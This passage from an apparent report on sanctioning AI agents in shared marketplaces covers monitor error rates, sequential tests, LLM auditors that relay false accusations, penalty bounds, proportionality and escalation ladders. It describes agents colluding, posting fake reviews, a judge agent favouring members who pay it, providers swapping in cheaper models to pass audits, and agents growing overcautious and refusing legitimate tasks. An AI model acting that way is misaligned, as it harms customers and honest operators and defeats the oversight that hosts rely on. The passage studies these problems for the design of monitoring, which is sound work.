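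Potential violators in the same experiment responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its severity. This favours a better monitor over a larger fine, at least if the host's agents behave like people.

Punishing on weak evidence can also undo the benefit of punishment. People usually give more in public goods games if they can pay to punish free-riders, but in most of these experiments the players know exactly what everyone gave. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), and Ambrus and Greiner, in a 2012 experiment, made that information uncertain. Participants still punished, and the option to punish raised cooperation less than usual or even reduced it. A likely reason is that contributors punished by mistake learn that contributing does not protect them.

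Uncertainty also affects whether people accept a central authority. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with different sanctioning arrangements. The popularity of central sanctioning depended on the combination of how well players could observe each other's contributions and whether cooperative players were safe from punishment. Operators of AI agents can also leave a marketplace, and those whose agents follow the rules have the most reason to leave if it often penalises their agents by mistake.

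### Collecting evidence over many rounds

A host usually watches the same agents for months. If it tests each agent every week and acts on the first bad result, its errors add up, as in the earlier 15-week example. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that players can apply after every round without this build-up.

In this model, the players of a repeated game agree that each will choose its actions at random in fixed proportions. For example, ten agents that share a queue of jobs might each agree to take an unpaid job half the time one comes up. A single refusal doesn't show that an agent broke the agreement, because a compliant agent refuses half the time. The test therefore checks whether an agent's whole history is consistent with the agreed proportions.

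Each agent has a score that starts at 1. After every action, the players multiply the score by the share of earlier rounds in which the agent chose that action, slightly smoothed so that the share is never zero. They then divide the result by the agreed probability of the action. The score of an agent that keeps to the agreement does not grow on average. If an agent refuses every unpaid job, its score after n rounds is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which soon becomes very large.

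Punishment starts when any agent's score reaches N/γ, where N is the number of players and γ is the risk of false punishment they will accept. Ville's inequality guarantees that a compliant agent's score has at most a γ/N chance of reaching this level, however long the game lasts. The chance that a group of compliant agents ever punishes anyone is therefore at most γ.

With ten agents and a γ of 5%, the bar is 200, and an agent that always refuses reaches it in round 12. With 1,000 agents, the bar rises to 20,000, but the same agent reaches it in round 19. Protecting a hundred times as many agents from false punishment therefore delays detection by only seven rounds. Small deviations take much longer to detect. An agent that refuses 60% of the unpaid jobs instead of 50% would typically go undetected for about 400 rounds.

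The test is guaranteed to catch a violator only if it sticks to one wrong mix. If an agent behaved well for a long time and then cheated, its good record would delay detection. Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer a second version that divides the game into blocks and checks each one using only that block's data. This works against any pattern of cheating, but the false alarms add up again. If compliant agents had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm in each block, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 blocks would be 63%.

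The weakness of both versions is that the punishment is permanent. After one alarm, all the players switch for good to a way of playing that is typically worse for everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. They have no procedure for checking the alarm or returning to how they played before. A host could keep the test and make the penalty temporary, but the proof that agents will cooperate relies on the permanent threat and would no longer apply.

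The test also requires the players to know how a compliant agent behaves, which is harder with a monitor's flags than with agreed proportions. A host could build a similar score from weekly flags, multiplying it by 19 after a week with a flag and dividing it by 19 after a week without one. This is sound if every compliant agent has a 5% chance of a flag each week, whatever happened before. It fails for an innocent agent whose phrasing sets off the monitor every week. After four weeks that agent's score would be 19⁴, or 130,321, far above the bar for 1,000 agents, and the host would punish it. The host should therefore use a different kind of check before acting on a long run of flags.

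### Working out who is to blame

When work passes through several agents before a fault appears, the host also has to work out which of them caused it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how well language models do this when they have to rely on the agents' own reports. Six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to accepting goods at a shop, and the experimenter inserted a defect at one of the first five. Each agent filed a report that could name the step it suspected. A different model, acting as auditor, then judged where the defect had entered. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

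When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor identified the faulty step in 26.0% of cases using their reports and in 63.9% using the raw documentation. When they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, it was right in about 63% of cases with either source. The agents' suspicions explain much of this difference. In cases of missing records, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step 95% of the time, regardless of which step was at fault, and the auditor nearly always picked a step that some agent had suggested. In the GPT-4.1 Mini runs where no agent had suggested the right step, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases using the reports, compared with 60.3% using the documentation.

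To isolate the cause, Arslan removed only the clause naming the suspected step from each report. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in runs where the agents had been wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had been right. Hiding the agents' suspicions therefore helps only if the agents are wrong often enough, which a host can measure using test cases with known answers. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, removing the clause helped even more and had no clear downside.

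More capable auditors had the same problem. With wrong suggestions from GPT-4.1 Mini agents, GPT-5 found the true origin in 5.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 13.5%. Without the suggestions, they found it in 28.1% and 52.5%. Even then, GPT-5 did worse than the cheaper auditor, so a host should not assume that a stronger model will judge more independently.

For false sanctions, the runs without any defect matter most. When every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 cases. But when one agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. This kind of auditor mostly passes accusations on, so a host that counted its verdict as a second independent check would make the mistake described above for copies of one model.

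The wording of the auditor's instructions also affects its verdicts. In an earlier run, the prompt stated that there was a defect, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the cases where there was none and no agent had reported one. A host should therefore ask whether anyone broke a rule before asking who did, and make clear that "nobody" is an acceptable answer. Arslan's data come from simulations, and the analysis of the deleted clause was exploratory, but the main effect appeared with all four auditors and in both settings.

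Diagnosing models do better on benchmarks that give them a fuller record, but still not well. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems for *Which agent causes task failures and when?* (2025). According to Arslan, their best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. The 2026 methods described earlier in this report identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time. Arslan also cites *Seeing the whole elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found gains of up to 76% when the diagnosing model saw the full record of a run instead of only the agents' outputs.

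Even if a host is certain that someone broke the rule, a method that identifies the culprit correctly two times in three leaves about a 67% chance that the agent it picks is guilty. By the threshold formula, this justifies a sanction only if the harm from wrongly imposing it is less than twice the harm it would prevent. A 67% chance is enough for a temporary hold or a closer look, but rarely for an exclusion.

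### Who keeps the record and who judges

A signed record can remove much of the doubt about who did what. In the simulated town where Anchor lived, Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared signed records with witnesses as ways of proving a report. The program upheld 36 of 39 reports (92%) when every action had a signed entry, and 21 of 50 (42%) when the proof came from witnesses.

The gap reflects the simulation's design more than any discovery about witnesses. The researchers set the chance of proof by witnesses in advance, using clearance rates for crimes in New South Wales, which ranged from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. With the signed record, they programmed the simulation to uphold every report that matched a recorded crime, and the three reports that failed matched none. The comparison does show how much a host could gain from signed records if its only alternative were about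 as reliable as human policing. A signature proves who made an entry, so it would settle whether an agent posted a listing but not whether the listing was misleading.

How far a record can be trusted also depends on who checks it. In the town shared by three organisations, the dishonest host upheld all 55 false reports, but none were upheld when the organisations checked the signed record independently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected this result, because under independent checking a report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own confirmed it, and at least one of these was always honest. With an honest host, the central platform prevented crime as well as independent checking did. Independent checking is therefore worth the extra work mainly where participants have reason to distrust the host.

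Agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, all without success, and no agent proposed removing any of the host's agents. The researchers had predicted that the complaining agents would report fewer crimes once their complaints failed. So a host cannot take continued use of its reporting system as a sign that its judgments are fair, and the operators would have to audit those judgments.

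Even a judge with perfect evidence may ignore it if it has a reason to. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games in which one of five agents, the leader, saw every contribution and could fine the others. In some games, members could also offer the leader payments. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders that looked after their own earnings fined free-riders who offered nothing 7.7 points on average, and those who made an offer 1.8 points. When leaders were instructed to put the group's earnings first, the average fines were 2.3 and 0.7 points. Members chose whether to make an offer, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who did not. However, without public disclosure, members who made offers received lower fines at every level of contribution.

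With self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders, allowing payments reduced group earnings by 8.4% when the history of contributions, offers and fines was private and by 20.2% when it was public. The loss may have been larger with a public history because members could see the payments working. After an offer that brought no fine, members kept offering payments and free-riding 75% of the time when the history was private and 94% of the time when it was public.

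Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered payments, and their leaders did not favour the agents that did. But when payments were possible and the history was private, self-interested leaders raised their fines by 26%, while contributions fell by 16%. A host that lets one agent judge others should therefore prevent the judge from receiving anything from them and limit how much it can fine them.

### Discouraging false reports without silencing true ones

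Much of a host's evidence comes from other agents, and competitors sometimes have an incentive to invent it. The obvious remedy is to penalise reports that the host rejects. If a reporter gains b when its report is upheld and loses r when it is rejected, and the host upholds true reports with probability s and false ones with probability f, then a false report loses on average when r/b is above f/(1 − f). A true report gains on average when r/b is below s/(1 − s). For example, if the host upholds 42% of true reports and 20% of false ones, the penalty has to be between 25% and 72% of the reporter's gain. Better proof widens this range. If the host upholds every false report, no penalty of this kind can work, because false reports never incur it.

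Honest reporters often gain very little, so even a small penalty may silence them. In the simulated town, a host that penalised every unproven report would have punished many truthful agents, since witnesses failed to prove slightly more than half of genuine intimidations. Reporting was already risky there. In the study that let agents report from anywhere, offenders committed crimes against agents that had reported them, 15 when proof came from witnesses and 17 when it came from the signed record.

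PerMIT avoids most of this by penalising a pattern of wrong reports instead of a single one. In its shared memory, a report is a decision to reject an entry as harmful. A rejection counts against the reporter only if the panel later clears the entry, and not if the dispute expires undecided. The first such mistake in each period has no penalty. Repeated mistakes temporarily suspend the agent's right to open disputes, and after a fixed number of mistakes the agent loses that right for the rest of the period. A suspended agent can still post warnings that other users see but that have no formal effect, and can still vote on panels, where votes are never penalised.

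In PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues measure a reviewer's wrong rejections per inspection, which again matters because of the base rate. For example, an honest reviewer with a 10% error rate might inspect 100 entries, of which 2 are poisoned. It rejects both of these and about 10 harmless ones, so about 83% of its rejections are wrong. For a saboteur that rejects all 100 entries, the figure is 98%, which is not very different. Per inspection, however, the honest reviewer's rate of wrong rejections is about 10%, while the saboteur's is 98%. PerMIT also requires a minimum number of inspections and sets the limit above the error rate of honest reviewers. Jiang and colleagues leave the length of suspensions and the steps of escalation to whoever runs the system.

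Online platforms in the European Union follow a simpler rule, Article 23 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), which EUR-Lex lists as in force. According to the wording in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, when people or organisations frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It must assess each case individually.

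Both schemes allow occasional mistakes and make suspensions temporary, but they protect honest reporters differently. The word "manifestly" in Article 23 excludes reports that were reasonable but wrong. PerMIT relies instead on the honest error rate, without assessing whether a rejection was reasonable. This suits a system that handles thousands of reports automatically, but it could suspend a careful reviewer that sees unusually difficult entries. Suspended reporters can still warn others under PerMIT, whereas a platform under Article 23 stops processing their reports, including any that are true.

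A marketplace of agents could sensibly warn the operator first, count mistakes per inspection, have someone review the reports before suspending a reporter, and keep showing a suspended reporter's warnings without acting on them automatically. None of this works if a suspended reporter can return under a new name. PerMIT's protection against coordinated attacks assumes a limit on how many identities an attacker can ever obtain, so a host that lets anyone register new agents freely should suspend the operator's account.

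## Setting the size of a penalty

A host that has enough evidence to penalise an agent must still decide how large the penalty should be. If the penalty is too small, agents still gain by breaking the rule, and if it is too large, honest agents leave because they are sometimes penalised by mistake. With a poor monitor, the same penalty can have both effects.

### The smallest penalty that deters

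Suppose an agent can gain g per round by breaking a rule, and every flag leads to a penalty of F. Breaking the rule raises the agent's expected penalty by the detection gap times F, so a self-interested agent complies if

(q₁ − q₀)F ≥ g,

so the penalty must be at least g/(q₁ − q₀). If the host penalises only some of the agents it flags, q₁ and q₀ should be the probabilities of a penalty instead of a flag.

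False positives raise the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating because compliance no longer fully protects an agent from being penalized. If cheating gains an agent 4 and is detected 50% of the time, a penalty of 8 is enough when the monitor never flags an innocent agent. At a false positive rate of 30%, the penalty must be at least 20. At 50%, an agent is penalized as often when it complies as when it cheats, so no penalty deters it.

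In the simulated town where Anchor lived, an agent gained 80 points from an intimidation, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record. Since agents reported about a third of crimes, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 240 points with the signed record and 500 with witnesses. The actual fine of 210 points was lower than both.

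Even a fine above the floor deters only agents that weigh it against the gain, which Anchor apparently did not.

### The largest penalty that honest agents accept

Let v be how much more an honest agent earns per round by taking part than it could earn elsewhere. It loses q₀F per round on average to false flags. Once this loss exceeds v, the agent does better to leave, or its operator withdraws it. The penalty F can therefore be at most v/q₀.

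The table shows both limits for a gain of 4, a surplus of 2 and a detection rate of 50%.

| False positive rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty honest agents accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 16.7% | 12 | 12 |
| 20% | 13.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 6.7 |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the host can choose any penalty from 8.9 to 40. At 20% or 30%, no penalty works. In general, a workable penalty exists only if

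q₁/q₀ ≥ 1 + g/v.

The left side is also the factor by which a flag raises the odds of guilt, so a monitor whose flags are weak evidence may not support any penalty. Here the gain is twice the surplus, and the monitor must flag violators at least three times as often as innocent agents.

Imposing a penalty can be worse than having none. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% and the host sets the penalty at 10. An honest agent earns 2 per round but loses an average of 3 to false penalties, so it leaves. A violator earns 6 and loses 5 on average, so it stays.

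The host can improve the monitor by requiring several independent flags before imposing a penalty. With two flags, the chance of a penalty falls to 25% for violators and 9% for innocent agents. This narrowly falls short, because the penalty would have to be both at least 25 and at most 22. With three flags, any penalty from 41 to 74 works. These penalties are much larger than before, but an innocent agent now incurs one in fewer than 3% of rounds.

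Otherwise, the host can reduce the gain from cheating or make taking part more profitable. With the original monitor, a penalty of 20 would become acceptable if lower fees raised the surplus from 2 to 6. An appeals process that quickly refunds false penalties also helps by reducing what innocent agents lose.

Real agents differ in how much they gain from cheating and how much surplus they get from taking part. The penalty must be large enough to deter the most tempted agent, but small enough that the honest agent with the thinnest margin still benefits from staying. A host that raises its penalties should therefore check whether small operators with clean records start to leave.

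### Experiments on wrongful penalties

People break rules more often when they might be punished anyway. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, gave 192 students in Milan the chance to steal €10 from another participant, with a fine of €10 for theft. In the first of two experiments, 29% stole when every thief and no honest participant was fined. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief was fined but so were half of the honest participants, 87% stole.

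The formula predicts much of this. Without errors, the detection gap was 1 and the floor was €10, equal to the fine. Either error halved the gap and doubled the floor to €20, so the fine was half as large as it needed to be. A €20 fine might have restored deterrence, but the researchers did not try one.

In the second experiment, each participant made a single decision, and wrongful fines weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittals did, with 92% of participants stealing under the first error and 75% under the second. This was probably because of how much money participants started with. An honest participant with €10 had an even chance of ending up with nothing, and stealing removed that risk. When the researchers adjusted the starting amounts so that theft improved a participant's prospects equally under both errors, the difference disappeared. Participants showed no additional aversion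 to unjust fines as such. If operators behave similarly, wrongful penalties will weaken deterrence most among those who can least afford them.

Lando, whom Rizzolli and Stanca cite, objects that penalizing the wrong agent for a violation that did happen does not weaken deterrence. An agent may be blamed for another's violation whether or not it breaks the rule itself, so complying lowers its risk of a penalty by as much as before. Suppose these mistakes add 10 percentage points to both the detection rate and the false positive rate in the example with a 5% false positive rate. The detection gap stays at 45 points and the floor at 8.9, but the ceiling drops from 40 to 13.3, so the mistakes still limit the penalty the host can set. The argument also leaves out the real culprit, who often escapes when another agent is blamed. If that brings the detection rate back down to 50%, the floor rises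 to 11.4.

Rizzolli and Stanca also mention Ehrlich's point that observers may mistake a wrongful conviction for a correct one and so overestimate the chance of getting caught. Observers could make the same mistake in a marketplace that publishes its penalties but not its errors. This would not reassure the agents that were wrongly penalized, however, and their operators can tell others about the errors.

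### Adding the loss of good standing

An agent can lose no more than it owns or has deposited, and the floor may be higher than that. The host can then add the threat of lower future earnings. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) shows how the two penalties combine. It models networks where independent providers use their own hardware to supply services such as storage or computing, and fixed code pays and audits them. Each provider deposits a stake S. If it fails an audit, it loses a fraction λ of the stake and moves to probation, where it earns less.

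For every profitable violation, Qazi divides the gain by the detection gap, which gives the floor derived above. Gains vary with circumstances, so this is done separately for each situation a provider may face. The largest result is the *deterrence ratio*, Γ. Compliance is then a provider's best choice in every situation if and only if

λS + δΦ ≥ Γ.

Here Φ is the value of the standing a provider loses by failing an audit, measured in the case where it has the least to lose, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The result assumes that taking part is worthwhile and that a provider cannot easily return under a new name.

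The worst situation matters because a penalty based on the average gain fails when temptation is high. Suppose an agent usually gains 4 by cheating but gains 9 in busy weeks. With a detection gap of 0.45, a penalty of 12 deters the agent in an ordinary week, but deterring it in a busy week requires a penalty of 20.

Qazi also proves that no stake or loss of standing can deter a profitable violation if the monitor flags it no more often than it flags compliance. If the monitor flags both equally often, violators and honest providers face the same penalty on average, and if it flags the violation less often, a larger penalty favours cheating. The proof covers only pass-or-fail audits, so a more detailed audit might still deter such a violation.

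Qazi's numerical example has a deterrence ratio of 20, a false positive rate of 5%, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum stake of 10. Complying costs a provider 10 per period, it could earn 2 elsewhere, and tying up the stake costs 10% of its value. The cheapest design takes the whole stake after a failed audit, which covers 10 of the 20. Loss of standing must cover the rest, so a provider in good standing has to earn about 10.5 more per period than one on probation. Probation ends after one passed audit.

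A provider on probation has to earn 13.5 per period to stay. This covers the 10 it spends on complying, the 2 it could earn elsewhere, 1 for tying up its stake and 0.5 for wrongful slashing. In good standing it earns about 24. Averaged over time, the network pays each honest provider 23.5 per period. If providers posted no stake, the network would have to pay 32.

The false positive rate in this example does not set a fixed limit on the penalty, because the network can raise its payments until honest providers are willing to stay. Doing so can be expensive. If the ratio of 20 comes from a gain of 9 and a detection rate of 50%, raising the false positive rate to 30% increases the ratio to 45 and the average payment to about 42. A marketplace may not have this option if its agents earn their money from customers.

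How much a host can rely on a stake depends on the kind of audit. Cryptographic proofs that a provider still holds a file catch nearly all cheating, so a modest stake is enough. Sampling the outputs of an AI service is a much weaker audit, because a provider can substitute a cheaper model. As the substitute's answers get closer to the real model's, the detection gap approaches zero and the necessary penalty grows without limit. Qazi recommends working on verification first in such cases.

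The model is not based on data, and it leaves out gains that grow with a provider's reputation. This omission is serious in a marketplace, where an agent with an excellent record may be able to commit the largest fraud. Loss of standing also matters little to an operator that plans to shut its agent down next week, so that agent's stake has to cover the whole floor.

### Penalties that make agents too cautious

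Instead of leaving, an honest agent can avoid anything that might look like a violation. Suppose the agent in the example could lower its false positive rate from 5% to 1% by giving up unusual but legitimate jobs worth 1 per round. This would reduce its expected false penalties by 0.04F per round, so it would give up the jobs once F exceeds 25. A host that wants these jobs done should therefore set the penalty no higher than 25, even though honest agents would stay at penalties of up to 40.

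Qazi's main result assumes that no action both costs more than compliance and triggers fewer flags. Without this assumption, the model has an upper limit of the same kind. Qazi compares the problem to people's over-compliance with unclear laws, which Craswell and Calfee described.

Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh sanctions against collusion could similarly discourage AI agents from useful cooperation. For example, two delivery agents that could share a van may avoid each other if the monitor treats every agreement as suspicious. Idowu and colleagues also describe a method that penalises a learning agent for several recent steps that led to collusion, instead of only the last one. This discourages long-term coordination, but it may also teach the agent to avoid the harmless steps among them.

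Neither paper measures how cautious agents become. A host could measure this by giving agents the same set of legitimate but unusual tasks before and after raising a penalty and counting refusals. If refusals rise, the host should clarify the rule and list acts that it will never penalise. This can reduce false flags without lowering the penalty for real violations.

### Rival ideas of proportionality

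The bounds usually leave a range of possible penalties, and proportionality doesn't clearly settle which to choose. Berman (2020) argues that philosophers agree only superficially that punishment should be proportional. They disagree about what makes an offence serious, whether a punishment can be disproportionately lenient, and whether the principle sets absolute amounts of punishment or only how punishments should compare with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* calls the absolute kind *cardinal proportionality* and the comparative kind *ordinal proportionality*.

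Economists mostly judge a penalty by what it prevents and what it costs. Becker (1968) showed in *Crime and Punishment* that if offenders care only about the average penalty, society can deter them more cheaply by catching fewer and punishing those it catches more severely. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, a host that checks one agent in ten each round can multiply the penalty by ten and save most of its monitoring costs. The range of workable penalties rises from 8.9–40 to 89–400. Innocent agents lose the same amount on average, but each false penalty is ten times as large and could bankrupt a small operator.

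Becker's result depends on offenders' attitude to risk. If they like risk, making punishment rarer and harsher weakens deterrence, and crime data from the time suggested that offenders did like risk. The kind of punishment also matters. Society loses little from a fine because somebody else receives the money, but it loses more from imprisonment than the prisoner does. A marketplace should prefer fines to suspensions where either would deter, because a suspension also deprives customers of the agent's work.

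Three other approaches conflict with Becker's in the following case. An agent can earn its operator $4 by posting a fake review. The monitor catches 1% of fake reviews and, for simplicity, never flags a genuine one. The smallest penalty that deters fake reviews is therefore $400, and the host confiscates a $500 stake from any agent it catches. Another agent might take $200 from a buyer and deliver nothing. The monitor catches 95% of these frauds, so a $211 penalty would deter them, and the host charges $250.

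Under Becker's approach, the $500 penalty is acceptable because it deters fake reviews without expensive monitoring. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) objected to uniformly severe penalties because they give an offender no reason to stop at a small offence. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Stigler called the incentive to choose a lesser offence *marginal deterrence*.

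The same problem affects the $500 stake. One fake review gains $4 and costs $5 on average, so it isn't worth posting. But if the host takes the stake only once, however many fake reviews it finds, posting many is still profitable: an agent that posts 100 gains $400 and expects to lose $317. The host could charge $500 for each fake review it catches, or check frequent reviewers more often. This works as long as the operator can pay. Once the agent has lost its whole deposit, the host has nothing left to take if it posts another fake review.

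*Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, by the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, raises a different objection. Von Hirsch argues that punishment expresses blame, so a heavier penalty implies a worse wrong. The seriousness of an offence depends on its harm and on how much the offender was at fault. Fining someone $500 for a fake review and $250 for taking a buyer's $200 would place more blame on the reviewer than on the fraudster, which is unfair even if it prevents violations. Von Hirsch allows considerable freedom in setting the overall level of penalties, but favours a moderate one because harsh threats obscure the moral message.

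Those who favour deterrence can reply that a penalty below $400 leaves fake reviews profitable, which harms honest sellers and misled buyers. They can add that the more serious violation has the higher expected penalty, about $238 for a fraud and $5 for a fake review. Von Hirsch's objection still applies, because it concerns the agents that the host catches. Two agents that did equal wrong should not receive very different penalties merely because one kind of violation is harder to detect.

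It is less clear that blame makes sense for software. Von Hirsch's theory is about people who can recognise that they did wrong, and Brooks (2025) questions its account of blaming even for them. But an AI agent's operator can deserve blame even if the agent cannot. An operator that ordered the fake reviews is more at fault than one whose agent posted them because of an unforeseen bug. A host concerned with desert would charge these two operators different amounts, even if the gain and the detection gap were the same.

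Containment would avoid much of the dispute, since it requires neither blame nor an estimate of the gain. The host could accept reviews only from agents that bought the product, or limit how many each agent may post. But such limits also burden honest agents, and they can become unfair if the host tailors them to predicted risk. Von Hirsch gives the example of two offenders who did the same thing, one of whom gets a longer sentence because he seems more likely to reoffend. Supporters of containment would answer that a restriction expresses no blame, but that distinction is unlikely to matter to an operator that loses a month of trade. A good compromise is to use the least burdensome restriction that works and lift it when the risk has passed.

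If a penalty is still necessary, the host can try to improve detection before choosing between deterrence and a fair ranking of penalties. Detecting 5% of fake reviews instead of 1% would lower the necessary penalty from $400 to $80, well below the $250 for fraud. More monitoring costs money, but Baumann and Friehe's experiment suggests that it may deter better than a larger fine. The host has to accept either an unfair ranking or some undeterred violations only if better monitoring costs more than the fake reviews do. In that case, a penalty of $400 or more would be hard to defend for agents whose operators did not intend the violation.

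### When many agents fail at once

A penalty can also depend on how many others broke the rule at about the same time. On Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators deposit a stake and vote on new blocks, a validator that signs contradictory messages is slashed, meaning it loses part of its stake. It loses more if many other validators are slashed within about the same 36 days. The extra percentage of its stake that it loses is roughly three times the percentage of all staked money that belongs to slashed validators. If slashed validators hold 1% of all staked money, each loses an extra 3% of its stake, and if they hold a third or more, each loses its whole stake.

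The reasoning is that a single contradictory signature is probably a configuration error, whereas an attack on the network requires many validators. The rule also gives validators a reason to run different software, so that one bug does not affect them all.

The deterrence formula supports larger penalties for joint violations when those violations are more profitable. Suppose a selling agent gains 4 by overcharging alone but 12 when ten agents raise their prices together. With a detection gap of 0.45, the penalty needed to deter the agent rises from 8.9 to 26.7.

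Simultaneous flags are much weaker evidence of coordination among AI agents, though. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that a study by the AI company Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same poor decision. A faulty monitor may also keep flagging innocent copies of one model. Ethereum hardly has this problem, because two contradictory signatures prove the violation. A marketplace that copied Ethereum's rule would increase the penalty just when a false alarm was most likely.

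Correlated errors can also harm operators more than independent errors with the same average loss. With a penalty of 20 and a weekly false positive rate of 5%, an operator with 100 agents loses an average of 100 per week. If the errors are independent, the loss is fairly steady. If all the agents are falsely flagged together, the operator loses 2,000 about one week in 20 and nothing in the other weeks. A small operator might leave after the first such loss, even though its average loss is below its surplus.

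When many agents are flagged together, the host should first find out what they have in common. If they share a model, the host can run one copy on reworded inputs and have a different kind of monitor check the result. If the flags disappear, the original monitor was probably wrong and no agent should be penalized. If the violation is real but comes from a shared bug, the host can restrict all the copies until they are repaired, and count the bug as one violation when setting the penalty. It should add a penalty for coordination only if it finds evidence of it, such as messages between the agents or a division of the profits.

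## Escalation, probation and expiry of old violations

Most sanctioning schemes penalise an agent more heavily if it has broken rules before. An agent that made one mistake can then correct it after a light penalty, and the severe penalties fall on agents that keep offending. But an agent's record also contains the monitor's mistakes, which build up over time. A host that escalates penalties therefore has to decide when old violations stop counting.

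### Why the first penalty is usually light

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water, some for centuries. She reported that their penalties for a first offence were often surprisingly small, and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In some Japanese villages, for example, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common forest might settle the matter for a little cash or sake, while the village could ostracise or banish a persistent offender.

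Ostrom argued that a member who usually complies may still break a rule in an emergency or by mistake. A small penalty reminds that person of the rule and shows everyone that somebody is watching, but a large one may cause resentment and make the person less likely to comply in the future.

A light first penalty also limits the harm from a monitor's errors. At a false positive rate of 5% per round, 64% of innocent agents receive at least one flag in 20 rounds, but only 8% receive three or more. If the first two flags lead to a warning and a small fine, most innocent agents avoid a serious penalty over that period.

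It is hard to tell from Ostrom's cases how much graduating the sanctions contributed by itself. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) lists graduated sanctions as one of eight principles she identified. Others include monitors who answer to the community, quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and a say for members in making the rules. A host that adopts only graduated sanctions would be missing the other seven principles.

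Laboratory experiments can test some of these features separately. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compared graduated with strict sanctions that participants imposed on each other. It also considered the argument that people cooperate more under sanctions they chose themselves because they see those sanctions as more legitimate. None of the experiments with AI agents described so far compared escalating penalties with a flat penalty, so the case for using escalating penalties among agents rests mostly on reasoning about errors and incentives.

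### Three ladders for AI agents

The simplest escalation scheme is Harré's. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in jail, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does. Each defection also adds a penalty of λk years, where k is the player's number of past defections and λ sets the severity. The first defection carries no penalty, but once λk exceeds 1, the penalty is longer than the year saved.

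If λ is 0.4, the penalties for the first four defections are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years. Unless its partner retaliates, an agent that plans ahead does best to defect three times, saving a total of 1.8 years, and then stop. This differs from Harré's expectation that forward-looking AI agents will avoid defecting even when the early penalties are light. If λ is above 1, an agent gains only from its first defection.

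The model also assumes that every recorded defection is real. If a monitor instead wrongly records a defection by a cooperating player in 5% of rounds, the player's expected total penalty is about 0.5λ over 20 rounds and 12.4λ over 100. The total grows 26-fold when the number of rounds grows fivefold, because each false record raises the penalty for later ones. Under a flat fine, it would grow only fivefold. Harré suggests that the count could fade over time, but doesn't work out how fast.

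Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a Cournot market with a sanction ladder of four states: active, warning, fined and suspended. Every firm starts as active and moves to warning if the monitoring program finds signs of collusion. A warning costs the firm nothing but appears in both firms' prompts. Further signs lead to fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension stops a firm from producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Suspensions were rare because they required sustained apparent coordination, and the program denied 244 requests that did not meet this condition.

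Warnings and suspensions end automatically after a set time, but a fined firm has to earn credits to recover. Two clean rounds in a row earn it one credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits, and unused ones lapse after ten rounds. A firm that recovers enough becomes "rehabilitated" for a short time and then active again. Firms rarely used this route. In 90 runs, they received 427 fines but earned only 30 credits and spent 24.

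A firm fined by mistake may be unable to recover, because a round counts as clean only if the market no longer looks collusive by the kind of measure that led to the fine. One firm in the simulation could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, so it had an innocent reason to concentrate on A. Doing so might get it fined for specialising and then make it fail the recovery test for the same reason. In a sample notice from round 25, a firm was still on the 100% rate with no clean rounds, although its most recent fine was in round 11. A host that uses escalating fines like these should also let a fined agent clear itself through a different kind of check.

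Johnson's sanctions for a shared knowledge base escalate from a warning to a ban, based on an agent's violations within a 50-round window, weighted by severity. Coordinating votes or abusing the system counts much more than a bad entry. Agents and operators can check their standing at any time and cannot plead ignorance of it.

Agents that seem broken go into quarantine instead, which adds nothing to their record. An operator can start a quarantine by reporting that its agent is faulty, which rewards early reporting. If an agent is later found to have been broken, Johnson's protocol can reclassify its earlier violations.

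A saboteur could claim to be broken, but it would gain little if quarantine were as restrictive as suspension and the host limited how often an operator could request quarantine. Johnson caps the length of quarantine so that broken agents do not take up reviewers' time indefinitely, but this means that an agent whose operator is slow to respond moves to the ordinary ladder, even though it is just as innocent of sabotage as before.

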